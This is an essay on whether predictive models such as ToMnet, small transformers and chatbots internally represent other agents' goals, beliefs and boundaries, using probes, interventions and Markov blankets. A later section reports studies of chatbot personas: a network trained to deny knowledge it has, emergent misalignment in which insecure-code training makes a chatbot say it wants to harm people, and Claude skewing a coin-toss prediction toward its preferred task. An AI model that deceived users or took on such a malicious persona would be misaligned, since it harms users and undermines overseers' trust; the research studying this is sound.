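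A more obvious problem was that agents trained with the standard method each developed a favourite landmark. In one run, agent 3 covered landmark 3 in 99% of successful episodes, so a decoder could predict its target almost perfectly by always giving the same answer. The results above therefore come from agents trained with a modified method that shuffled their order in every episode, so that none could rely on fixed partners.

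The researchers also paired single agents from the standard method with two "Sheldon" agents, each of which always goes to its own fixed landmark, so the trained agent only had to take the remaining one. Agent 3's team covered all three landmarks in 78% of episodes when agent 3's favourite landmark was left free, but in only 5% and 2% when one of the other two was left free. Agents from the shuffled training did about equally well with Sheldon agents and with their usual partners.

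These tests measured the team's success, not the decoder's accuracy, but the networks' design limits what a decoder could have found. Suppose one partner always goes to landmark 1 and another always goes to landmark 2. If each starts from the same place, a network with no memory and no information about the partner's identity receives the same input for both, so it can represent what partners in that position usually do but not what this one wants.

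### ToMnet and its vector for each agent

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, designed a network, ToMnet, that does have access to an agent's past. It watches an agent in several earlier episodes and the beginning of the current one, then predicts what the agent will do next. It has three parts:

e_char = Σⱼ f(τⱼ)

e_mental = g(τ_now, e_char)

prediction = h(x, e_char, e_mental)

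Each *τⱼ* records one past episode, *τ_now* is the current episode so far, and *x* is the present state of the grid. The *character vector*, *e_char*, summarises what is specific to this agent, and *e_mental* summarises its state of mind in the current episode. The functions *f*, *g* and *h* are neural networks trained together on prediction alone. Their weights encode what all agents have in common.

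In one experiment, agents moved around a grid with walls and four coloured objects, and each agent strongly preferred one object. When the researchers limited ToMnet's character vector to two numbers, the vectors for agents with different favourites fell in different regions of the plane. This happened even when ToMnet was trained only to predict an agent's next step, so the separation did not require explicit training on goals.

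Location could not explain this result, because the researchers placed the walls, objects and agents at random in every episode. An agent that went to the top left for the pink object last time may have to go to the bottom right for it now, so a network should remember the object's identity rather than its old position. The video networks in the Baby Intuitions Benchmark had a character vector modelled on ToMnet's and still failed when the objects swapped places. A network can store a goal in a dedicated vector, but the training data affect whether it learns one that carries over to new situations.

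ToMnet also learned to separate a preference from a habit of taking whatever is nearest. The researchers heavily penalized movement for a fifth of the agents, so these agents usually went to the closest object. If an agent had gone out of its way for the orange object, ToMnet predicted that the agent would seek orange from anywhere on a new grid. If the agent had taken a nearby green object, ToMnet mostly predicted that it would take something nearby again. The same choice of object can thus be strong or weak evidence of a goal, depending on how far the agent would have had to go for the alternatives.

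The character vector was harder to interpret with more complex agents. These agents were neural networks of three kinds. Some were blind, some could see nearby squares but had no memory, and some could both see and remember. The researchers could see no structure in a vector of eight numbers. After they added a penalty on the amount of information in the vector, two of the numbers separated the three kinds of agent, and another two separated agents by the object they preferred. Knowing where the model stored its information about an agent was therefore not enough to make the agent's goal easy to read or to separate from its other traits.

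The vectors also separated agents that could see but not remember into two clusters, a division the researchers had not known about. When they set the vector to the centre of each cluster, ToMnet predicted that one kind of agent would follow walls clockwise and the other anticlockwise. This intervention changed the predicted behaviour in a way that made sense, and it shows that an agent's vector can encode a habit of movement as well as a goal.

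ToMnet was also tested on agents that could be wrong about where their goal was. An agent saw its preferred object, walked away to complete another task, and then set off to return. Sometimes the objects changed places in the meantime. If the agent could see the swap, ToMnet predicted that it would be much less likely to return to the old location. If the swap happened out of view, ToMnet predicted that the agent would still go there, even though ToMnet's own input showed the whole grid. The results were similar when ToMnet's training included no such swaps. However, seen and unseen swaps differed less in ToMnet's predictions than in the agents' actual behavior, because the predictions also changed somewhat after swaps the agents could not have seen.

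An agent that returns to an object's old location may still be pursuing that object. A test that only checks whether the predicted path follows the object would wrongly count a predicted return as a failure to represent the goal.

By the four tests, ToMnet's character vector is tied to one individual, but only because the researchers supplied the records of one agent at a time. ToMnet therefore does not have to identify which of several figures performed an action, whereas an ordinary video or language model does. *ToMCAT* (2025) uses the same kind of vector for teammates, but averages over past episodes instead of summing them so that the number of episodes can vary.

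Variety in the training data matters for this design too. In *Interactive Agent Modeling by Learning to Probe* (Shu, Xiong and colleagues, 2018), an observer learns about an agent that always crosses a room through the nearest gap in a wall. If the gap never moves, the observer may learn the route but not why the agent takes it. Shu and colleagues therefore let the observer move pieces of the wall, and rewarded it for changes in its own summary of the agent. This observer predicted the agent's actions in new layouts much better than ToMnet did after passively watching the agent in the fixed layout. On *AGENT* (2021), another benchmark based on infant research, a variant of ToMnet also generalised less well than a model with built-in planning.

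### Sequence models and traffic

ToMnet's designers built in a specific place for information about an agent. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) looks for goals in a transformer that has no such place. The transformer was trained on the behaviour of agents that visit a series of targets on a grid, and the data did not include which target an agent was heading for. Linear probes could still decode the current target from the residual stream deep in the six-layer network. Probes close to the output became less accurate when the network had trained for more than 100,000 steps.

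This is one of the most direct results on goals in a sequence model, but the probe may be detecting the agent's likely path rather than its goal. An agent's recent steps point towards its target, and the targets it has already visited hint at which comes next. The researchers could test this by probing when an agent has just reached one target and has not yet moved towards another, using tasks that lead to different next targets from the same point.

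Traffic forecasting also requires telling a driver's goal from the car's likely path. A car that slows down near a junction may be about to turn or may only be keeping its distance from the car in front. In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2024) used linear probes to read features of road users' motion from the hidden states of forecasting transformers, with high accuracy. They then added the direction between hidden states with opposite features during forecasting, which changed the predicted movements but kept them physically feasible.

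The features are therefore decodable and the intervention affects the forecast, but features that describe only motion, not a goal, can pass both tests. If a researcher makes a car's predicted path bend to the right, the intervention may have changed the model's representation of the driver's destination or only of the car's motion. Closing the road on the right would help distinguish the two. The model should predict a detour if the destination changed, but there is no reason to expect one if only the direction did.

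Probing a model for its own goal is easier in that the researcher can specify the goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) told a language model to reach a marked square on a grid, then decoded the square's rough location and several of the model's planned moves from its activations. The model did not have to infer that goal from anyone's behaviour, so the result does not show that it would represent another agent's goal the same way.

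### An experiment to separate goal from path

In a convincing experiment, the researcher would train a sequence or video model only to predict what happens next in scenes with at least two agents. Each agent would have its own preferred object. The walls, objects and starting positions would change between episodes. The researcher would label each agent by the object it was programmed to seek. Labelling it by where it ended up, as Matiisen and colleagues did, would misstate its goal whenever it failed to reach its object or was mistaken about where the object was.

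The researcher would train a linear probe on ordinary episodes to read which object an agent wants, then apply it unchanged to episodes designed to separate the explanations. Suppose the agent has always chosen the ball, which has usually been on the left, with the bear on the right:

| Change to the scene | Probe reads the goal | Probe reads the usual place | Probe reads the direction of movement |
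|---|---|---|---|
| Objects swap in view; agent has not moved | ball | bear | no clear answer |
| A wall forces a detour that starts towards the bear | ball | ball | bear |
| Objects swap out of the agent's view; agent walks to the old place | ball | bear | bear |

The last row is the most demanding because the agent is about to reach the bear, and a good model should predict this. Only a variable for the goal should still have the value "ball". The probe could also get this right by detecting which object the agent touched last, so some episodes should include agents that once had to settle for the bear because a wall blocked the ball. Others should include shapes pushed into an object, as in the control by Li, Yasuda and colleagues.

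The probe would also have to beat an untrained network and a classifier that receives each agent's position, velocity, distance from every object and record of past contacts.

The researcher would then test whether the model uses the variable. This takes two episodes with the same layout, one where the agent wants the ball and one where it wants the bear, both stopped before the agent moves. Copying the activations along the probe's directions from the second episode into the first should make the model predict a route to the bear. If a wall is in the way, the predicted route should go around it, even if the agent has to set off in the opposite direction. If the variable encoded direction instead, the model would predict a path straight into the wall. The researcher should check that the result holds from many starting positions and compare its size with the effect of copying the whole state.

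The second agent lets the researcher check whose goal the variable represents. Editing the variable to change the first agent's goal should not change the second agent's predicted route, except where the two would get in each other's way. The researcher would then swap the agents' positions, since a variable for "the agent on the left" would give the wrong answer after the swap. Finally, the researcher would probe the edited state for the first agent's position, speed and knowledge of the layout. If these stay the same while its predicted route changes, the model represents that agent's goal separately from its path.

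## Agents represented only through predicted behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent who knew this could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. The rival program explicitly represented many things, but not that it should get its queen out early. That tendency emerged from calculations about other things.

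A network that predicts people could work in the same way. It might have no variable for what Noor wants and still correctly predict that she will go to whichever fridge has the milk. The experiment described above would then find no representation of her goal in the network, even if a goal would explain every prediction.

Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, considers what could make the designer's remark true by looking at the running program rather than its code. A rule to bring out the piece that currently has the highest rating doesn't mention the queen, but in most games a program following it may form the goal of bringing the queen out early. Likewise, a goal nobody could find in a network's fixed weights might still appear in its activations.

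If the program never forms that goal, the tendency could come from the order of its calculations. For example, it might check moves by its weakest pieces first and turn to the queen only if no other move is good enough. If it scores moves by how aggressive they are, few early moves will pass, and it will get to the queen too soon.

The tendency to bring the queen out early could also depend on the opponents. A program with poor tactics for controlling the centre may have to bring out its queen to protect its knights whenever its opponent plays well. Cummins compares this to directions such as "two lefts, then a right", which lead to a particular house only given a particular street layout. If the early queen were anyone's goal in this case, it would be the opponent's.

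Finally, the program might contain the instruction "early in the game, deploy the queen" and execute it mechanically. Cummins says that such a program doesn't believe it should deploy its queen, because it can't reason from the instruction or revise it in light of evidence.

The designer's remark fits all of these programs, but they would respond differently to a change of opponent. Against weak players, the program with poor tactics might leave its queen on its starting square, while the one with the instruction would still bring it out.

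### Explicit and implicit representation

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh proposed in 1990 that information is more explicit the faster a system can access it. *Mental Explicitness* (Steiner, 2005) sets out the reasoning. Written words have a definite place and meaning, keep that meaning when moved, and are immediately clear to a reader. Kirsh doubted that mental representations share all these properties, and put more weight on access. One of his conditions is that a system can read a symbol in constant time, without a search or calculation that grows with the problem. By this standard, "42" represents the number more explicitly than "the square root of 1,764" does.

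A linear probe comes close to Kirsh's standard because it does the same short calculation on every input. In Othello-GPT, "mine" and "yours" are more explicit than black and white, because reading a disc's colour also requires multiplying by a value that represents whose turn it is. But a probe shows only that a researcher can access the information, and Kirsh's standard concerns access by the system itself.

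Steiner objects that this standard is too generous, because knowledge stored in a network's weights would count as explicit whenever the network could easily use it, even if it was not using it at the time. Steiner instead calls content explicit at a given moment if the network then contains a distinct structure whose function is to carry that content. The structure may share some of its neurons with other structures, but not all of them at once. In a transformer, this definition limits explicit representation largely to the activations of the current run, which are also what probes take as input.

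A model represents a goal explicitly if its activations contain a separate variable for the goal that later calculations can use, and implicitly if information about the goal shapes its predictions without such a variable. Dennett calls implicit representation "tacit". *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a researcher at Google DeepMind, uses his argument that some knowledge must be tacit. A chess player could look up a stored rule for how knights move, but would still need the ability to apply it. If applying a rule always required another stored rule, the process would never end. Similarly, a network might move knights correctly using a collection of circuits and habits, with no separate feature for the rule.

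Ramsey (2007), in *Tacit representation and its problems*, argues that cognitive science should stop calling such dispositions representations at all. In a review of Ramsey's book, Sprevak explains the proposal that scientists could describe most supposed representations as causal relays or dispositions and work much as before. Ramsey makes an exception for internal models that a system uses as simulations to solve problems, according to *Representation Reconsidered*, a review that shares the book's title. Ramsey's argument is a good reason for caution about implicit goals, because "the model implicitly represents Noor's goal" may add nothing to "the model predicts that she will go to the milk".

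Probing can also miss a tendency that every agent in the training data shares, because a probe learns only from differences between inputs. If every player in the training games brought out the queen early, a network could build the tendency into its weights, and there would be no contrasting games from which to train a probe. If only half the players did so, the network would have to infer from the moves which kind of player it was predicting, and its activations would have to differ between the two kinds.

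### A walker with two possible targets

Even when the activations differ, it can be hard to show that they represent a goal. Suppose someone walks along a corridor with a target at each end. The walker is equally likely to be heading for either target, and each step goes towards the chosen one with probability 0.8. A model is trained on many such walks to predict the next step.

The walker steps right, right, left. The probability of these steps is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 if the target is on the right, and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 if it is on the left. The odds are therefore 4 to 1 in favour of the right target, which means a probability of 0.8. The next step is to the right with probability

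0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

A model could make the same prediction without considering targets. Let *n* be the number of right steps minus the number of left steps, here 1. Each right step multiplies the odds by 4 and each left step divides them by 4, so

log odds = *n* ln 4

P(next step right) = 0.2 + 0.6 × 4ⁿ / (1 + 4ⁿ)

The second formula also gives 0.68. The model could learn this formula as a fact about corridors, that people who have mostly gone right tend to keep going right.

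No probe can distinguish this counter from a variable for the walker's goal, because each is a fixed function of the other. A linear probe might fit the probability of the right target better than its log odds, but that would only show which scale the model stores the number on. An intervention can't distinguish them either. Raising the stored number by 2 ln 4 changes the predicted steps exactly as two more steps to the right would, which is also how they would change if the odds of the right target against the left were multiplied by 16. The number is decodable and the model uses it, so it passes the first two tests whether it is described as a counter or as a goal variable.

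Now suppose that, after the same three steps, the walker reaches a place where the way to the right is a dead end. The routes to both targets start with a step left, but the route to the right target then goes round the obstacle. The model receives the layout as part of its input.

| Prediction | Goal variable | Counter |
|---|---|---|
| Next step is left | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Odds for the right target after that left step | 4 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
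| Step after that is right | 0.68 | 0.50 |

A model with a goal variable predicts this left step whichever target the walker has, so the step doesn't change the model's odds on the target. The counter treats it like any other left step.

An intervention can now also test whether the stored number represents the goal or is a counter. Suppose a researcher reverses the number just before the detour, so that it favours the left target by 4 to 1. If the number represents the goal, the prediction for the detour step stays at 0.80, and the probability of going right on the following step falls from 0.68 to 0.32. If it is a counter, the probability of a left step at the detour rises from 0.32 to 0.68.

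Ward (2026) proposes a similar condition for a system's own goal-like states, that such a state is a representation only if it can help bring about its outcome through more than one behaviour. The condition also suits a model's variable for another agent's goal.

A single familiar detour cannot show whether the model represents the goal, because the model could learn an exception for that detour, predicting left there and leaving the step out of its count. It would then get every row of the table right, but a new layout would expose the exception. To handle every new layout correctly, the counter would have to count only steps that favoured one target over the other, and the model would have to combine that count with the map to predict the next step. We would then have no reason to deny that the model represents the goal.

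### Belief states in small transformers

The odds on the walker's target are a simple case of what an ideal predictor keeps track of. A *hidden Markov model* is a data source that is always in one of several hidden states. At each step, it emits a symbol and may move to another state, with fixed probabilities. The best way to predict it is to keep a probability for each hidden state. Together these probabilities form the predictor's *belief state*, *η*, which changes after each symbol *x* according to

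η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Each entry of the matrix *T⁽ˣ⁾* is the probability that a source in one given state emits *x* and moves to another given state. Dividing by the denominator, where **1** is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities sum to one. The walker's hidden states are the two targets, which never change. Starting from (0.5, 0.5), the three steps give 0.064 and 0.016, which become 0.8 and 0.2 after the division.

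A belief state in this sense belongs to the predictor and concerns the data source, which need not have beliefs of its own. This differs from Noor's belief about the pitcher, which belongs to the agent being described.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on data from such sources, then used linear regression to read the belief states from the activations. One source, Mess3, has three hidden states, so each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the points that can occur form a fractal pattern. The researchers found the same pattern in the 64 numbers of the final residual stream. It emerged gradually during training. A regression fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to the centre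 of the triangle.

A second source, RRXOR, is more relevant to goals. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Someone who knows where each three-bit cycle starts doesn't need the first bit to predict the second, but will need it to predict the third. Many of the source's 36 possible belief states therefore give the same prediction for the next bit.

The transformer represented these states differently. Distances between its representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95), but matched differences in next-symbol predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). A model needs to make this kind of distinction at the detour, where the walker's target doesn't affect the next step but does affect the one after. The regression succeeded only when it used all the layers together, so a probe on any single layer would have missed much of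 the pattern.

Finding belief states in a model is much weaker evidence than finding a representation of an agent. These sources contain no agents, and the same method would work on the phases of a traffic light. The data also don't determine what the hidden states are, since, as Shai and colleagues point out, infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same data. They expect transformers to represent belief states for the smallest of these models. In the open corridor, the hidden state could equally be the walker's target, a habit of turning one way, or a slope in the floor, because belief states distinguish pasts only by the futures they lead to.

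The experiments also tested only whether belief states are decodable, not whether the transformers use these representations to update their predictions, although Shai and colleagues consider that likely. Another researcher set a transformer's weights by hand so that it solved the RRXOR task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. Training therefore seems to favour a linear representation that the task doesn't require.

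How far the results extend to realistic data is also uncertain. The data sources had three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. For board games or language, a full belief state would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a transformer could represent it only in compressed form. That compression might discard information about a particular person.

Shai and colleagues suggest that the board is the belief state in games such as Othello and chess, because it determines the distribution of future moves. That is true of Othello-GPT's random players, but a full belief state for human chess would also have to include the players' skill.

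Within this framework, Shai and colleagues treat each user in a language model's training data as a separate component of the source, so the model has to infer both who is writing and what state that person is in. A model that did this would have a variable tied to an individual writer. Their experiments used only single-component sources, so they did not test whether models do this.

### Does a simulated agent exist only in the predictions?

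In 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus distinguished between a simulator and what it simulates. On this view, a language model is like the laws of physics for a world made of text. It determines how the text is likely to continue. Characters with goals can appear in that text, but the goals belong to the characters, not the model.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops this idea for chatbots. During its initial training on text, a network learns to simulate many characters. Further training refines one of them, the Assistant, the character that users talk to. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is. On what they call the operating system view, all goal-directed behaviour comes from the characters. On the opposite view, the network has goals of its own and only plays the Assistant. A third possibility is that the network has learned a simple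 router, which selects a character to suit the situation.

The distinction between simulator and simulated suggests an argument that there is no agent to find inside the network:

1. Training rewards a network only for accurate predictions.
2. The predictions, together with the text so far, determine everything a simulated agent does.
3. Networks that work differently inside can make the same predictions.
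4. A simulated agent therefore exists only in the predictions, and nothing inside the network need correspond to it.

The first premise is roughly true of initial training, though chatbots are also rewarded in later training for good replies. But accuracy alone does not determine how a network works inside. The hand-built RRXOR transformer and the trained one both solve the task, yet training produced the linear representation.

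Marks and colleagues give an example that bears on the second premise. Developers train a network to answer questions knowledgeably but deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network might simulate Alice, who knows what happened and lies about it, or it might switch to simulating Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, no character is lying. Someone who saw only the denials would say the chatbot wants to hide what it knows, much as Dennett's designer said the program wanted its queen out early.

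Further predictions could distinguish the two cases. If a user asked about another 2024 event during the Olympics conversation, Alice could answer and Bob could not, unless the router switched back. The second premise is therefore plausible only if "the predictions" include what the network would predict in situations that never arise.

The third premise becomes less plausible as the range of situations grows. In the open corridor, a counter, a goal variable and a table of every possible walk would all give identical predictions. For walks of 20 steps, the counter needs only 21 values, while the table needs 1,048,576 entries, and every new layout would require another table. Many mechanisms can match a goal variable in familiar situations, but far fewer could do so in every situation with limited memory.

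Even if all three premises were true, they would imply only that a network doesn't have to represent the agent internally, and actual networks might still do so. Marks and colleagues, by contrast, believe that a network has to maintain a psychological model of the Assistant, including its beliefs and goals, to simulate it.

Whether it matters that an agent exists only in predictions depends partly on what an agent is. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), distinguish interpretationists, who attribute beliefs and desires to a system when this explains its behaviour well, from representationalists, who also require suitable internal states. For an interpretationist, a character with stable predicted behaviour could have real desires even if no probe found them, whereas a representationalist would want evidence of internal variables that represent those desires.

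### Does good prediction require agent variables?

The opposing argument starts from situations like the detour:

1. What an agent does in a new situation depends on its goals and beliefs as well as its surroundings.
2. To predict the agent well in many new situations, a network must have whatever information the past provides about those goals and beliefs.
3. A network of limited size can use this information only by representing it as variables, which it combines with the new surroundings.
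4. A network that predicts well enough therefore has variables for the agent.

The first premise isn't true of everything that seems to pursue a goal. Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, describes how a female cricket finds a singing male. Her hearing is tuned to the song of her species, and each burst of sound turns her towards it and moves her a little way, although she appears to recognise the song, locate its source and plan a route. A model that represented her as having the goal of reaching the male might wrongly predict that she would walk away from the sound to get round a barrier. A simple rule may predict the behaviour of the cricket, or of the opponent's paddle in Pong, better than a goal does.

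The second premise has some mathematical support. Shai and colleagues cite a proof that a recurrent network can predict the next symbol as well as possible only if its state contains all the information from the past that helps predict the entire future. Transformers, however, can look back at earlier positions, so the information need not all be present at the latest one. The proof also concerns perfect prediction, and a good but imperfect predictor can leave out information that rarely affects its predictions.

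The third premise is the doubtful one. If any function of the activations counts as a variable, a network that has the information also has the variable, and the premise is trivially true. If only simple functions count, the premise may be false. The hand-built transformer predicted perfectly without a linear belief state, and Othello-GPT may work out legal moves with hundreds of local rules. A network could also assemble the information each time it is needed, which would explain why the search for a lasting emotional state in Claude failed. ToMnet has a vector for each agent, but its designers built that into the architecture.

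Marks and colleagues discuss a result that offers some support for the third premise. When developers train a chatbot to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests, it may start to say it wants to harm people. Training on essentially the same code doesn't have this effect if the prompts ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that writing insecure code unasked is evidence of a malicious character, while writing it on request is evidence only of an obedient one.

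This resembles the detour, where a left step is no longer evidence for the left target. A network that only learned to produce more bad code, and became more harmful in proportion, would have changed equally in both cases. Another possible explanation is that a chatbot that already writes insecure code on request has little to learn from those examples, so the training may change it less in every respect. To rule this out, researchers could compare chatbots that had changed by the same amount.

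Researchers studying GPT-4o also found an internal feature that became more active after training of this kind. Changing the feature's strength increased or reduced the harmful behaviour, so the network uses it. The same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so it represents a trait that many characters share rather than a particular character.

A variable that describes one agent can also affect predictions about something else. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which the user tosses a coin to choose its task, a probability puzzle for heads or a program for poisoning a city's water for tails. The message breaks off just before the result, so the network has to complete the user's sentence. It chose "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 variants, it consistently favoured the result that led to the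 task the Assistant prefers, while the same network before its chatbot training usually gave the two results about equal probability.

The Assistant has no control over the coin, so its preference should not affect a good prediction of the toss. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may affect everything the network generates, or that the network may have learned to predict stories that turn out as the Assistant prefers. The network could also have the same preferences as the Assistant. More simply, training may have made any text leading towards a harmful task less likely. To test this, researchers could use pairs of harmless tasks, one of which the Assistant finds tedious. If the network's predictions still favoured the toss that led to the preferred task, they could look for a variable representing that preference and check whether reversing it also reversed the predicted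 toss.

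## Whether an agent has a boundary inside a model's activations

A model may have variables for what an agent believes, wants and feels without grouping them as a unit. Three boundaries are easy to confuse. The first is the boundary of the agent's body in the depicted world, such as its skin or the outline of its figure on a screen. The second separates the variables that describe the agent from the rest of the model's activations. The third separates the parts of the network that compute those variables, such as a group of attention heads, from the parts that don't.

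Whether Noor is a bounded entity depends on the boundary around her variables, and the other two boundaries can fall elsewhere. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, traced how CodeLlama-13B tracks objects in numbered boxes. The heads that linked an object to its box in the opening description hardly overlapped with those that did so for an object added later. Yet both sets of heads led the model to pass on the objects' positions along the same directions. A boundary around the heads would therefore separate two objects that a boundary around those directions would keep together.

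| Definition | Boundary it addresses |
|---|---|
| Variables that screen an agent off from its surroundings (a Markov blanket) | usually the body in the depicted world |
| A cluster of variables that share information | the variables, in the world or in the model, depending on what the researcher records |
| A system that would act differently if its actions had different effects | none of the three |
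| A separate set of directions for each agent | the variables in the model |

### Markov blankets and agents that move

A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that separates two other groups of variables statistically. For someone who knows the values in the blanket, learning about one group gives no further information about the other. If *I* is the inside, *E* the outside and *B* the blanket, then

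P(I, E | B) = P(I | B) P(E | B)

Suppose a fridge is equally likely to contain milk or not, and Noor can see only a light on its door, which is meant to be on when there is milk and is right 90% of the time. She believes the light 80% of the time and otherwise believes the opposite. She therefore believes there is milk with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 if there is milk and 0.26 if there is none, so the fridge's contents are informative about her belief. But once we know the state of the light, the contents tell us nothing more about her belief. The probability that she believes there is milk is 0.8 if the light is on and 0.2 if it is off, whether or not there is milk, so the light is a Markov blanket between the fridge's contents and her belief.

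*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* applies Markov blankets to whole people. The environment affects a person through their skin and senses, and the person affects the environment through their actions. This separation is only approximate, since a virus, for example, can get in without the person's senses registering it.

Abram Demski published an argument by Sam Eisenstat that such a blanket cannot follow an agent that moves. Suppose a causal graph of the café has a variable for each patch of floor at each moment. If Noor always takes the same route, we can easily list the variables she will occupy. But if she goes to whichever fridge has the milk, a list that covers only the left-hand route misses her when she goes right, and a list that covers both routes always includes some empty floor. No fixed list contains all of Noor and nothing else. The same is true of almost anything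 we would call an agent, because agents respond to their surroundings.

A Markov blanket is defined by the probabilities of the variables before their values are known, so seeing which way the agent goes doesn't help identify one. Once every value is known, all the variables are trivially independent, and any set would count as a blanket.

One reply is that the blanket can consist of variables defined relative to the agent. The temperature of Noor's skin is a valid variable, even though it depends on different patches of floor at different times. A comment on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* makes a similar point about a grasshopper. Jumping left or right changes the grasshopper's position, which is one of its properties, but does not change its boundary.

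The worry is that calculating the temperature of Noor's skin from the variables for the floor requires finding her skin first. Demski answered that someone can know that skin temperature and a few other variables form a blanket without knowing where the skin is. Demski no longer endorses the original argument, because it assumed that the blanket's variables had to fit neatly into the causal graph.

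The reply preserves the definition, but it does not provide a way to find an agent. It also makes the agent's inputs harder to distinguish from its outputs, because a variable calculated from the whole scene has no obvious place in the causal graph.

### Following a character through a transformer

Much the same problem arises inside a transformer, with layers and text positions in place of patches of floor. The facts about Noor are in different places in every story, so a fixed list of positions can't follow her. (The text also completely determines the activations, so "independent" can only mean independent across many texts.)

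A boundary drawn around a character's name would miss most of what the model represents about her. In the lookback experiments, information about the drink stayed at the word for the drink until a question required it. Tang and colleagues found something similar with prompts that list the contents of seven boxes, then add, remove or move objects, and end with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the". At that last word, linear probes could tell whether an object was in the box named in the phrase with nearly 90% accuracy on the objects mentioned (chance is about 50%). Probes for which box each object was in, regardless of the box named, stayed below 30% (chance is about 12%).

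The model apparently gathered the contents of the box in question and not those of the others. Probes also could not read a box's updated contents at the sentence that changed them. Each probe read only one position, so a complete record could still exist spread across many. Boxes are much simpler than people, so this is only indirect evidence about characters.

A boundary defined relative to Noor would therefore have to be something like "whatever attention retrieves when the model predicts something about Noor". Its contents would differ between, for example, a prediction about her drink and one about her mood. The researcher would also still have to know how the model picks out Noor before tracing what it retrieves.

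There is a partial answer in labels like the ones from the lookback experiments. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model texts in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They proposed that the model marks Alice and France with one label and Bob and Thailand with another, and that it does this by addition:

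activation = f(item) + b(label)

Averaging the difference between first and second items over many texts then leaves only the difference between their labels. The researchers could swap the labels without changing the names or countries by adding this difference to one item and subtracting it from the other. The table gives the accuracy of the answers, judged against the original text.

| Labels exchanged | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
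|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| The countries' | 0% | 3% |
| The people's | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping either pair of labels made the model give each person the other's city, and swapping both pairs restored the original answers. Random vectors had almost no effect. Feng and Steinhardt also altered the model's position codes as if the two people had traded places in the text, and the answers barely changed. The model therefore matches each person to a city by label rather than by location, as an agent-relative boundary requires, but the label only lets the model find the facts about Noor.

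### Grouping variables by shared information

A researcher could also record many variables and look for groups that belong together, without starting from a known agent. Unsupervised Agent Discovery, a method published in December 2025, applies this approach to simulated machines in a shared environment. It groups variables by mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It then checks whether each group has an approximate Markov blanket, allowing a small amount of leakage. If the check fails, it repeats the process with fewer, larger groups. Finally, it sorts each group's variables into senses, actions and internal states.

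In the simulations, machines that interacted or shared resources soon merged into a single agent. Machines that behaved identically also merged, as solar panels in different places would if they responded to the sun in the same way. The method needed a lot of data and tended to misclassify variables that rarely changed.

All of this would cause trouble inside a language model. Characters usually appear in the same story because they interact, so their variables would share information, and the method might merge Noor and Ben whenever they agreed. A character's goal may stay the same for a whole story, and the method handles constant variables worst. The method could also group variables by role rather than by character. If the model represents the current speaker's anger and wishes along fixed directions, the two will be related, and the resulting cluster would describe whoever is speaking.

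Researchers do have one advantage with a network, which is that they can intervene on it instead of relying on correlations.

### Agents defined by how they would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent in terms of interventions, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

Their example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves in the direction it chose with probability *p* and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability *q*. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

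pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

| *p* | *q* | Cheese if it chooses right | Cheese if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

A mouse that wants the cheese, and has had enough trials to learn the odds, will switch to left if the cheese usually moves there. It will also switch to left if the ice usually reverses its steps, so that it ends up on the right. The researcher can then separate the mouse's goal from its means by handing out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up. The mouse no longer has a reason to adapt to the ice, because its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese.

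By this definition, a rock that perfectly blocks a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A thermostat is not an agent either, because it would keep turning on the heater even if the heater started cooling the room. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if the heater cooled the room. Kenton and colleagues likewise count the training process of a game-playing network as an agent, but generally not the finished network, because its policy no longer changes.

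A character can pass this test even if the network predicting her can't. A researcher could add to the story that each fridge's handle now opens the other fridge, and that Noor knows this. If the model predicts that she will pull the right-hand handle to get milk from the left-hand fridge, the predicted Noor adapts as an agent would.

This test uses only the text and the predictions, so it can identify Noor as an agent without locating her in the activations. A model with a separate variable for her goal and a model that represents the goal only implicitly could both pass. Kenton and colleagues' method produces a graph that shows which variables are decisions, which are goals and what influences what, but not which physical parts make the decision. Similarly, someone could work out from a company's prices that it is maximising profit without knowing which office sets the prices.

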